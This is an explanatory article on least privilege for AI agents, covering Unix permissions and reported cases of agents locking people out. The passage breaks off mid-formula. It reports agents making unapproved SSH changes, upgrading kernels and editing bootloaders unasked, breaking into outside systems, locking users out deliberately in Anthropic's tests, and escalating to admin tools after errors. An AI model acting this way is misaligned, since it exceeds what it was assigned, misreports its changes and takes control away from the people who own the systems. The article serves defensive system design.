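# Least privilege and write isolation for AI agents in shared systems, and how root access leads to lockouts

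## What root access is and what least privilege means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call web services, then reads the results and picks its next step. Many agents work in shared environments, meaning machines, accounts, code repositories or online services that several people or agents use at once. How much damage an agent can do there depends on what its account is allowed to do, which is usually far more than its task requires. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the root account can do nearly anything, and root access means control of that account. Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should have only the permissions its task needs. Write isolation keeps an agent's changes in a separate place until someone accepts them. Both help contain mistakes, including those that cause lockouts, where a person entitled to use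 a system can no longer get in.

### How the system decides whether an action may happen

Every running program on Linux is a process, and every process has a user ID and one or more group IDs. Every file and directory has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The bits are divided into three sets, one for the owner, one for members of the group and one for everybody else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing. On a directory, the execute bit lets a process reach the files and directories inside.

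When a process tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks only one of the three sets of permissions. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, it uses the owner's set if the process runs under the owner's account, the group's set if it doesn't but a group matches, and the last set otherwise. The process also needs permission to pass through every directory on the way to the file. If any of these permissions is missing, the request fails with "Permission denied". The result doesn't depend on who typed the command or why, so an agent that runs under a developer's account gets the same result the developer would.

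Root is account number 0, and traditional Unix systems skip all of the kernel's permission checks for it. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page lists several dozen powers this gives root, including changing the owner of any file, killing any process, rewriting the firewall, loading code into the kernel and rebooting the machine. Since version 2.2, Linux has been able to grant these powers individually, although one is so broad that the manual's notes to kernel developers call it "the new root". Other kinds of system also have administrative rights, meaning the power to change accounts, permissions or settings. The owner of a code repository or the administrator of a cloud account has such rights without using a Unix root account.

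Administrators can avoid logging in as root by putting `sudo` in front of a command. According to the Linux manual's *sudo(8)* page, sudo checks a policy file to see whether the user may run the command, usually asks for the user's password, and then runs the command as root. This is a simple form of elevation, which is a temporary grant of extra permissions for one step. A variant, `sudoedit`, gives the user a temporary copy of a protected file to edit and then copies it back, so the editor never runs as root.

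A sudo policy can allow a user to run a few named commands or all commands. If it allows all of them, the user can run anything as root by typing sudo before the command. After the user enters a password, sudo by default doesn't require it again in that terminal for five minutes, so a command that an agent launches there during that time can run as root without a prompt.

Suppose an agent is assembling a software package in a working folder that contains a miniature copy of the system's layout, including its own `usr/lib`. To clear out that copy of `usr/lib`, the agent should run `rm -rf usr/lib`, but it writes `rm -rf /usr/lib`. A path without a leading slash starts from the current folder, while a path with one starts from the top of the file system. The command the agent wrote therefore targets the libraries that much of the machine's software loads when it starts.

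Deleting a file on Linux removes its name from a directory, which requires write permission on the directory rather than on the file, according to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page. Normally `/usr/lib` belongs to root, and only root can write there. An ordinary account is neither the owner nor in the group, so the third set of bits applies, and it has no write bit. The command prints a column of "Permission denied" errors and removes nothing. With `sudo` in front, the command runs as root and the kernel skips that check. The files are deleted, and programs soon fail to start, including, on many systems, the ones that let people log in.

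(Root has a few limits. The kernel refuses even root's delete on a read-only file system, or on a file with the "immutable" flag. But root can usually lift both.)

A program running under an ordinary account can still damage the files in that account's home folder, because the account owns them. If the account is the developer's own, a mistake there can destroy the developer's documents, keys and unsaved work. File permissions keep one account's programs away from other accounts' files, but they do very little to protect an account's files from its own programs.

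### Least privilege and its companions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial about machines that many people used at the same time, gives the classic statement of the principle, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason it gives is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The second is that when something goes wrong with a privilege, few programs need auditing because few hold it. Under this principle, an agent whose job is to tidy a log folder would be able to write only in that folder.

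Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles in all, and three of the others come up constantly with agents.

- **Fail-safe defaults:** access starts at nothing and the rules list what is permissible, so an agent whose configuration never mentions the payroll database cannot open it.
- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object against current authority, so that if an administrator withdraws an agent's right to a repository in mid-session, its next write fails, whichever tool it uses.
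- **Separation of privilege:** a dangerous action needs two keys in different hands, so an agent can prepare the deletion of a customer database, but the deletion runs only after a person approves it with a credential of their own (a password, key or token that proves the right to act as some account).

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. People quickly notice a missing permission because it stops work, but they may never notice a missing prohibition, because in normal use nobody attempts the action it should have blocked. Missing prohibitions are a worse problem with agents than they were in 1975, since an agent looking for a way to finish its task may well try things that no employee would.

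Saltzer and Schroeder also counted "denial of use" as a security violation, alongside leaking and altering information, and noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. A lockout by a well-meaning agent fits that description closely. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

Least privilege can fail when people apply it to one permission at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve other accounts' access to it. Each of the agent's permissions looks harmless on its own, but together they give it effective access to the data if it can influence a second agent.

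### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions also help less when a program works for several people at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, described as nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that turns source code into something runnable, was stored in a system folder. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

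Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence, with no way to state which one it was relying on for each write. The programmers' code was correct until somebody added the licence. To notice the error, they would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Least privilege would have partly prevented this. If the compiler had been licensed to write only to the statistics file, the billing file would have been safe, but the next user could still have named the statistics file and wiped it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. This sense of the word is older than Linux's. The user gives the compiler a token for the debugging output, the staff give it one for the statistics, and the compiler writes each output using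 the token supplied for it.

An agent that takes requests from a whole team is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose its account can edit every page of the company wiki, and an intern who can edit only a few pages asks it to save some meeting notes. The agent chooses to put them on the page that holds the emergency contact list. The wiki checks the agent's account and accepts the edit, though it would have refused the same edit from the intern.

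### How an agent differs from an ordinary process

An ordinary process, such as Hardy's compiler, runs fixed code that somebody wrote beforehand, and much of access control relies on that. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app's developer builds it for a fixed purpose and chooses the permissions it will request, and an outsider can analyse the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed code to analyse, and no developer knows its task in advance. The task comes from a user's request, and the user may know nothing about security.

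Their example is a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for hosting code, that the work is done. The right permissions are to open that issue and to write in its comment box, and to touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent no longer needs the comment box. So nobody could have written down the correct set before the first request arrived, and it was out of date by the second. (How to work out such a set is a problem of its own.)

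Agents are also less predictable than the programs access control was designed for. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes that an agent may behave differently across identical runs, so one clean trial is weak evidence about the next. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) concludes that a static permission model is insufficient for agents and that their permissions need explicit scopes, time limits and a way to revoke them. That seems right, but static checks are still useful because they stop errors like the stray slash in `/usr/lib`, whatever the agent intended.

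Most deployments grant permissions much more coarsely than the GitLab example. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent receives authority. A user can delegate it, so that the agent acts as the user, or an organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. Either way, the permissions stay fixed after they are issued, and permissions broad enough for everything the agent might do will often exceed what any single task requires. People have long been given excess permissions too. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held.

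The first route is the common one for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which work on a developer's own machine. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent. The paper looks for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over with their protection intact, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections such as privilege separation, resource limits and logs that the program cannot alter. When an agent starts a sub-agent to handle part of a task, the sub-agent inherits the parent's permissions, although least privilege would call for a smaller set.

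"Ring 0" is the processor mode in which the kernel runs, so the title exaggerates if taken literally. An agent running under an ordinary account is an ordinary process, and the kernel restricts it to that account's permissions. The comparison applies within those permissions, where everything the agent does carries the same authority, whether the idea came from the user's request or from a file the agent read.

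*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) draws the comparison differently, treating the model as an untrusted user and the surrounding software that carries out its tool calls as the kernel. This version is probably more useful for someone setting up an agent, because it shows that checks belong in an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. In many of the open-source assistants the paper considers, the control loop, tools, memory and file access all run at one level of trust, and some of the security rules are only sentences in the model's instructions, with no software to enforce them.

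### Permission, assignment and three sources of damage

An agent can do damage through error, through overreach or because of an attack. An error is an attempt at the right thing that goes wrong, like the slash. Overreach is an action that the agent carries out correctly but that was never part of its work, such as cancelling another team's job to free up a machine while repairing one team's build. In an attack, an outsider steers the agent, for example through text in a web page it reads. Withholding write permission stops all three, since the kernel checks permissions regardless of motive. If the agent has the permission, overreach is the hardest of the three to identify, because the system has recorded a permitted action by an authorised account.

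An agent overreaches when it acts outside its assignment, even if it has permission. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes permission, which means that the platform will not stop the action, from assignment, which the paper calls delegation and which means that somebody gave the agent that work. Software enforces permission, while assignment depends on process, review and convention. For example, an engineer may have access to live systems and restart a service that belongs to another team. If nobody requested the restart, it counts as an incident, although the platform allowed it.

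In symbols, let $P$ be the set of actions the system permits and $D \subseteq P$ the set the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is then an action in $P \setminus D$, permitted but unassigned, that changes something. Merely looking doesn't count. On a typical build system an agent's account can cancel any job in the project, so all of those cancellations are in $P$, while its ticket covers one sequence of jobs, and only those are in $D$. (In real deployments $D$ sometimes sticks out of $P$, when an agent has work it lacks the permissions for. Elevation exists for that case.)

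Error and overreach can be hard to tell apart from outside. According to Kanchi, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had wrongly believed that everything they could reach was meant to be in scope, in effect inferring $D$ from $P$. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists permitted actions unrelated to the user's task among the things a manipulated agent might do, but this case shows that an agent can take such actions without being manipulated.

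Kanchi thinks an administrator cannot shrink $P$ until it equals $D$, because permissions are tied to roles and change slowly, while assignments change by the hour with each task, and no organisation rewrites its access policies for every ticket. This is a fair description of how companies treat their staff, but it is less clearly true of agents, whose credentials software can issue and withdraw in seconds. Kanchi does exempt agents that run in a tight sandbox for each task. Some gap between $P$ and $D$ will still remain, if only because instructions in plain language leave the edge of $D$ vague.

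Researchers who score agents have had to define what a task implicitly authorises, and they define it narrowly. In the scoring rules of *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent may mark an email as read without an explicit request only if it also replied to that message, filed it or otherwise dealt with it. The rules allow no implied changes to calendars or support tickets. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of agents that pass work to one another, adds that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never widen it. Completing the preparations for an action doesn't authorise the action either, so an agent that has built and tested a release still needs authorisation to publish it.

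With root access, $P$ covers almost everything the machine can do, including changes to the accounts, keys and login services that other people use to reach it. $D$, however, may be one line in a ticket.

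## How agents with root access have locked people out

On a Unix-like machine, most of the settings that control who can log in belong to root, so an agent without root access can rarely lock other people out. Two people have described in some detail how an agent with root access locked them out of their own machines. In several other accounts, agents with fewer privileges did something similar.

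### Why root turns an ordinary error into a lockout

To reach a remote Linux server and administer it, a person depends on several things working at once:

- The bootloader, a small program that runs when the machine powers on, has to find a kernel and start it.
- The firewall has to let the connection through.
- The login service has to be running. On most servers this is SSH, which gives remote users an encrypted command line. The program that provides it is `sshd`.
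- The account has to exist and have a working shell, the program that reads typed commands. `sshd` also has to accept the user's password or key. A file called `authorized_keys` in each user's home folder lists the keys that count.
- For administrative work, sudo has to run and find a policy file it can trust.

A fault in any one of these is enough to lock someone out. An ordinary account can break only its own login, for instance by emptying its own `authorized_keys`, while root can change every item on the list for everyone.

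An agent with root access can lock people out with a command as ordinary as `chmod 777`, which gives every account permission to read, write and execute a file. People use it to get rid of permission errors. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents on shared computing clusters issue this command and retry commands under sudo. If root applies `chmod 777` to a whole directory tree, people can lose access because the permissions are too generous. By default, `sshd` ignores a user's key file if other accounts can write to it. Sudo fails too, because `chmod 777` clears the "setuid" bit that makes it run as root whoever starts it. Oracle's *Permissions Troubleshooting* shows the error that appears when the sudo program doesn't belong to user 0 or lacks this bit. Sudo also fails if its policy file doesn't belong to root or if anyone has write permission on it, according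 to the ArchWiki, the handbook of the Arch Linux distribution.

Repairing the policy file takes two short commands that must run as root, and most administrators become root through sudo. Logging in directly as root would avoid the need for sudo, but Oracle's cloud machines don't allow it over SSH by default. An administrator in this position can still log in, read the error and look up the fix, but can't apply it.

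Some of these faults also stay hidden for a while. `sshd` reads its configuration when it starts, and bootloader settings take effect only at the next boot. Open sessions normally survive a restart of the login service, so an agent working through one can break the service, keep running commands and report success, and the fault goes unnoticed until someone next tries to log in.

People who are locked out can usually still use the hosting company's console, which acts like a screen and keyboard plugged into the machine. The hosting company Ahosting says that every provider offers a console that works without the network, so a firewall mistake doesn't block it. But the console still requires a password, and people who always log in with keys may not know one. *How I almost lost access to the Oracle Cloud server* describes this happening to annimon, with no agent involved. Annimon got back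 in by starting a second machine on the same private network and connecting to the broken one from there.

Without root, an agent can run a much more destructive command and still leave all of this intact. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series from Docker, whose products isolate programs from one another, describes a report that the developer Mike Wolak filed in October 2025. Claude Code had run a recursive delete from the top of the file system on Wolak's Ubuntu installation. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, which hold basic commands, the files needed for starting up, and the settings for accounts, SSH and sudo. The command repeated the `/usr/lib` mistake on a larger scale, but only the files that Wolak's account owned were at risk.

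People often give agents root for convenience. TecMint's *Audit Linux User Accounts, sudoers, and SSH Keys*, a chapter of a course for system administrators, has readers use Claude Code to look for stale accounts, sudo rules and login keys. The previous chapter has them set up sudo to remember their password so that the agent can run administrative commands. On the support forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a reply in the thread *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore* suggests letting the agent run `apt`, Ubuntu's package manager, as root without a password. The reply sensibly advises keeping the list of such commands as narrow as possible, but even a list containing only `apt` is quite broad, because `apt` can install a new kernel.

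### Two lockouts through root

The fullest account is *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, by Phil Rentier Digital. The author rented a server that ran several web services, normally logged in through SSH, and asked an AI assistant to audit the server's security and performance. The assistant read the configuration and reported seven findings, which the author thought were good. The author approved two fixes. One was to turn off X11Forwarding, which lets programs on the server open windows on a user's own screen. The other was to stop Ollama, a program for running language models, which was using up the memory.

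Within thirty seconds the agent had done the following:

1. It barred root from logging in over SSH.
2. It emptied root's `authorized_keys` file.
3. It limited login attempts to three per connection.
4. It gave users 30 seconds to complete a login, and put that line inside a "Match" block, a section whose settings apply only to one named user.
5. It restricted SSH to two named users, in a line below the start of the same block.
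6. It took away the login shell of an account called linuxbrew.
7. It restarted the SSH service.

Both approved fixes were in place by the end, but neither is among the seven changes listed, so the original summary of seven changes, two of them approved, is inaccurate.

Several of these changes are standard advice for hardening a server. The fourth caused the lockout, because `sshd` treats a login time limit inside a Match block as a syntax error and won't start. The restart therefore stopped the working service without starting a new one. Emptying root's key file wasn't what kept the author out. The eventual repair deleted only the faulty part of the configuration and restarted the service. SSH logins then worked again, presumably through an ordinary account, since root still had no keys.

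Getting back in took two hours. The author first tried a private network that also reached the server, but it led to the same dead service. The author then remembered n8n, an automation tool still running on the server with its own web page. Through n8n, the author could run code on the server, read the configuration and find the bad line. The author also saved a three-line repair script on the machine, but the script needed root access, which n8n had no way to get.

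The hosting company's console was the last resort. It worked, but it garbled the author's French keyboard so badly that typing a slash was impossible. In the end the same agent wrote a small program that sent the right characters to the console, and the script ran. (The post doesn't explain how anyone got past the console's login prompt with that keyboard, so some steps are missing.)

Least privilege would have prevented only part of the damage in this case. A read-only account would have been enough for the audit, but the approved change to X11Forwarding required write access to the SSH configuration file and a reload or restart of the service. The line that broke the service was in the same file. Limiting the agent to the access this change needed would have protected root's keys and the linuxbrew account, but the agent could still have broken the login service. To prevent that, someone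 would have had to check the edited file before it took effect.

The second case, from 2024, is simpler. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had written an agent in a few hundred lines of Python that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop and read the results. He asked it to connect over SSH to his desktop, whose network address he didn't know. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, quoting The Register, reports that the agent searched the local network, found the desktop and logged in with his keys. Shlegeris had expected it to stop there, but the account it had logged in to could use sudo.

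Shlegeris had walked away and forgotten about the agent. According to his post, which Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* reproduces, he found ten minutes later that it had started upgrading the desktop's software, including the kernel. When the machine didn't pick up the new kernel, the agent edited the configuration of Grub, the bootloader. Shlegeris was amused and let it carry on. The agent rebooted the machine, which then failed to start.

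At that point nobody could log in to the desktop with any account, because its operating system wasn't running. Shlegeris had physical access to the computer, and the usual remedy is to start such a machine from a USB stick and repair the bootloader. The owner of a rented server would have to rely on whatever rescue system the hosting company provides.

The upgrade may not have been outside the agent's assignment. A commenter under Slashdot's summary quoted instructions from the agent's prompt, including "you don't need to ask before installing software" and one to continue without the user's help wherever it could. The same commenter noted that the desktop's login message had shown 227 available updates. If the quotations are accurate, the request covered one connection, but the agent also had standing instructions to keep going. Editing the bootloader still looks like overreach, but reasonable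 people might disagree about whether installing the updates was.

### Lockouts without root

Administrative rights on a cloud service can have the same effect as root on a single machine. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave a coding agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud and says it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". In the quoted remark, Yegge doesn't say what the agent was supposed to be doing or how he recovered. The agent's rights came from the cloud account, so limiting root inside each machine would have made no difference.

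Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a case in much more detail in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and places in a group chat, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, and some could use sudo. The team let several people use the same agent, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

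Natalie Shapira asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was. Shapira then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some unsuccessful suggestions, it raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, Ash asked for confirmation, and she approved again. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the account had been reset.

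After Ash deleted its email application, its owner, Chris Wendler, could still see the password in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Wendler later had to reinstall the agent's email by hand. Shapira and colleagues write that deleting the application also prevented the owner from using it. That is true of the copy on Ash's machine, but Wendler evidently still had the mailbox. Ash lost access to the mail, and Wendler lost a setup that had taken a long time to build. Shapira and colleagues don't say that the deletion needed root, and an agent can usually delete its own email settings without it. The case is a borderline lockout at most, and a weak example of what root can do.

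The reset does show a drawback of restricting an agent too much. A tool for deleting a single message would have made it unnecessary, though whether Ash should have obeyed Shapira at all is a separate question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an organisation that ran agents internally for a year. Permissions that were too narrow left its agents working from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences.

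A safety measure can also cause a lockout. *My Safety Tool Locked Me Out of My Own AI Session* describes a faulty hook in Claude Code. Hooks are scripts that run before the agent uses a tool and can block it. The new hook had a syntax error, which made it exit with code 2, the same code that tells Claude Code to block the action. Because the hook applied to every tool, the session couldn't read files, edit them or run commands for two hours, so the agent couldn't be used to repair the hook. Root access wasn't involved, but an administrator with a broken sudo has the same problem.

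### Deliberate lockouts

In the cases so far, nobody has shown that the agent was trying to keep a person out. But Anthropic has described tests in which its model locked users out deliberately. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, says the model would frequently take "very bold action" when it found serious wrongdoing by its users, had a command line, and had instructions like "take initiative" or "act boldly". The actions included locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

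The system card doesn't show a lockout step by step. In its published example, the model was working for a simulated drug company when it found plans to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and it emailed regulators and a news organisation before the user could intervene. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler instructions. It also said that earlier models behaved this way, though somewhat less often.

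Anthropic searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. The counts are not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 locks people out, and are even less reliable for newer models, because they cover drastic actions of every kind and the testers had designed many of the conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

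A lockout can be partly deliberate and partly mistaken. The agent on the rented server meant to block root logins as a security measure, but there is no sign that it meant to lock everybody out. Ash chose to wipe its email setup after a warning and two confirmations, but was wrong about what this would achieve. A deliberate lockout can also rest on a factual mistake. Anthropic warned that bold interventions could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information about its users.

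Testing a configuration file before restarting a service catches a misplaced line, but it doesn't stop an agent from disabling someone's account with a valid command. Removing the agent's power to change other people's accounts works in both cases, and it also protects against outsiders. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports another case from *Agents of Chaos*, in which an impostor got administrative rights reassigned.

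The table sets out the main cases. The last column is a judgement about each case and not something that anyone has tested.

| Case | What the agent held | What its task needed | Step that shut people out | How access returned | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server audit (Phil Rentier Digital) | Root on a rented server | Read access, then one changed SSH setting and one stopped program | Restarting SSH with a line in the wrong place | Hosting company's console, after two hours | Review of the edited file before the restart |
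| Desktop upgrade (Slashdot) | An account that could use sudo | An ordinary login | Editing the bootloader settings and rebooting | Slashdot mentions no repair | An account without sudo |
| Email reset (Shapira and colleagues) | Unrestricted command line and control of its own email setup | A way to delete one message, if the owner agreed | Wiping the local email setup | The owner reinstalled it by hand | Owner's approval for changes to the setup |
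| Cloud project (Willison) | Access to live cloud systems | Not stated | Wiping a database password and locking the network | Not stated | No credentials for live systems |
| Claude Opus 4 tests (Anthropic) | A command line in simulated workplaces | Varied by test | Locking users out on purpose | No real user lost access | No power over other people's accounts |

### Whether root was the cause

There is a good argument that root access only made the lockouts possible, and that the cause was how the agent behaved or how its user instructed it. Administrators use root every day and seldom lock themselves out, though Annimon's trouble shows that people can do so without an agent's help.

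Phil Rentier Digital argues that an AI assistant tries to fix every problem it has found, with no concept of fixing only two out of seven, and that he should have told it to fix "only" those two. One evening is little evidence for such a general claim about AI assistants, though Anthropic noticed similar behavior in Claude Opus 4, which tended to clean up a whole piece of code when the user had asked for one specific change. But Shapira and colleagues found that their agents usually stopped to ask for detailed instructions, even when ordered to act on their own. They allow in the paper version of their study that faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this. Overreach seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, which makes it hard to predict for any particular agent.

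Blaming the missing "only" is also too generous to the agent. Approving two items from a list of seven is a clear enough instruction, and most human colleagues would have understood it.

The argument for blaming root is that an ordinary account can't rewrite the configuration of `sshd` or Grub. Without root, the same models with the same prompts and misunderstandings would have got error messages, and both machines would have kept working. Wolak's report is the closest comparison, though it isn't a controlled experiment, since the task and the machine were different. The agent there made a far cruder mistake than a misplaced time limit, but the system still blocked the deletion of its protected directories.

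Root access also affected how long the lockout lasted, because most of the delay came from having no second way to act as root. Once the author could see the rented server's files through n8n, the fault was easy to find and the repair took three lines.

Root access didn't cause the agents' mistakes, but it determined how much damage they did. The second point is more useful to someone setting up an agent, because they can set its permissions in advance but can't control how it will interpret an instruction. Denying the agents root would have changed nothing in the cases of Yegge's agent, which did its damage through a cloud account, and the faulty hook, which did its damage through a blocking script. The clear lockouts all involved control over something that people needed to get in or to get work done, and on a Linux server root controls nearly all such things.

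### How much the case reports can show

This evidence comes from very few reports. Docker counted at least ten public incidents, across six major tools, in which coding agents acted without sufficient limits between October 2024 and February 2026. The count covers damage of every kind, and Shlegeris's homemade agent isn't one of the six tools. Many of the best-known incidents involve lost data rather than lost access. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* describes one, the deletion of a database belonging to the car rental software firm PocketOS.

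These stories also come only from people who chose to publish them. Shlegeris found his amusing. The post about the rented server is written for entertainment and ends by asking readers to subscribe to a newsletter. Docker has products to sell to worried developers. A company that loses an internal server for an afternoon has little reason to tell anyone, so the true number of lockouts is surely higher than the published one. But nobody counts the sessions in which an agent used root and nothing went wrong, so the rate can't be estimated from these reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats two self-reports of its own as proof that a kind of failure can happen, not as a measure of how often it does. Shapira and colleagues also state that they were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating failure rates.

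None of these reports describes an agent disabling the accounts of other people or agents on a real machine they all used. In both root cases, the person who lost access had started the agent on their own machine. The closest report involving a group of agents is in AI Digest's timeline of its AI Village experiment. Gemini, locked out of its own Google account, asked Google for help on Twitter and included its password in the post, and Twitter suspended Gemini's account. The agent lost its own access rather than removing anyone else's, and the timeline doesn't mention root.

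The effect on a shared server is therefore partly guesswork. A failed restart of the login service would lock out everyone who wasn't already connected, including people who didn't know an agent was at work. But a second administrator with a root session still open could repair the file in a minute or two.

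## Working out which permissions a task needs

When an agent is denied root access, someone still has to decide which permissions it gets. One way is to derive them from the task, which is quick for a single task but becomes laborious when there are a hundred.

### From a task to a list of permissions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the steps of the task.
2. For each step, name the object it touches and whether it reads or writes.
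3. Allow those combinations and deny everything else.
4. Add a permission only when there is a record of a step that needed it.

Here a permission means one operation on one resource, following Parkinson and colleagues. For example, "read the issues in repository A" is a permission, but "read issues" is too broad because it doesn't specify a repository.

The running example is a coding assistant that works on GitHub through tools GitHub provides for agents. The user signs in using a classic personal access token, a kind of password for programs, with the broad `repo` scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools.

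Below are the pairs for a user who can reach 25 repositories, an illustrative number. This is a simplified count in which every tool acts on one repository at a time.

| What the assistant holds | Tools | Repositories | Tool and repository pairs | Pairs that can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with the `repo` scope | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Only the tools narrowed | 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
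| Only the repository narrowed | 40 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Both narrowed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Narrowing only the tools stops all writing, but the assistant can still read issues in 24 repositories unrelated to the request. If the assistant is limited to one repository but keeps all its tools, it still has 16 ways to change that repository. As in the GitLab example, the next request will need a new list.

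"Read or write" is a coarse distinction. Parkinson and colleagues add a third class, administering, for changes to settings or to who may do what. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 on six criteria: whether it changes data, runs code, reaches outside its environment, touches secrets, has broad effects and leaves lasting changes. It counts only the amount above what the task requires as excess. The six criteria make good extra questions for the second step of the procedure. Installing a package, for example, is a write that also runs somebody else's code, and the package stays installed after the task ends.

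A harmless action can still fall outside the permissions a task needs. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of skills (add-on packages of instructions and code for agents), counts an action as over-privileged if it goes beyond what the prompt authorizes or if the task doesn't need it.

### What agents choose when they have a choice

It would be much simpler to give an agent both narrow and broad tools and trust it to use the narrow ones. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested eleven models this way in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task, five turns, and three narrow and three broad tools, any of which could complete the task. The first call to a narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to that tool would have worked. The agent failed if it used a broad tool while a narrow one remained untried.

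Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Small open models did worst, with Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama 3.1 8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. (Newer models have since replaced them, and the study doesn't show how those behave.)

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. In another case, a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. It called the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error with an instruction to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that ignores all the enrolment rules, and reported success. Agents do something similar when they retry a command under sudo after a permission error.

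Most models chose tools with administrator rights, or tools that skip safety checks, more often than tools that affect extra people or systems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 72.7% for administrator rights, 74.1% for skipping safety checks, and 28.3% for affecting extra people or systems. Infrastructure tasks also had some of the highest rates.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the agent to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. It helped, but less once the narrow tools started failing. The second was an existing method of safety training against harmful requests. It made Qwen2.5-7B far less willing to do harm, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing narrow tools for harmless ones seem to be separate skills.

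Training aimed at this problem worked better. The models first learned from about 2,000 worked examples, then practised with rewards for finishing the job using narrow tools and penalties for turning to broad ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering reached 18.9%. Scores on general tests barely changed. The practice scenarios differed from the test scenarios, but in both, narrow tools failed once and then worked. The improvement may therefore be smaller when real tools fail in other ways.

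Even in the best result, the agent used a broad tool it didn't need in almost one in five scenarios. Limiting its tools through a setting outside the model works better, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have.

### Five places to apply the list

Removing unneeded tools is the first of five controls. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a filter that decides at every step which tools an agent can see. An agent summarising an email, for instance, doesn't see the tools for sending or deleting mail. Their test used 100 tools, 26 of which could change, send, share or delete something, or move money. The filter reduced the number of these 26 visible at each step from all of them to an average of 0.18, and a scripted agent still completed every task.

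The second control is timing. An agent that replies to an email does need the sending tool, but only at the end. In Iyer and Babu's design the tool stays hidden until the system has recorded a confirmed recipient, and the confirmation has to come from a trusted source, such as the user, rather than from the text of a message. The filter also plans the route to the goal. It gives each possible sequence of tools, $\pi$, a score and takes the lowest:

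$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

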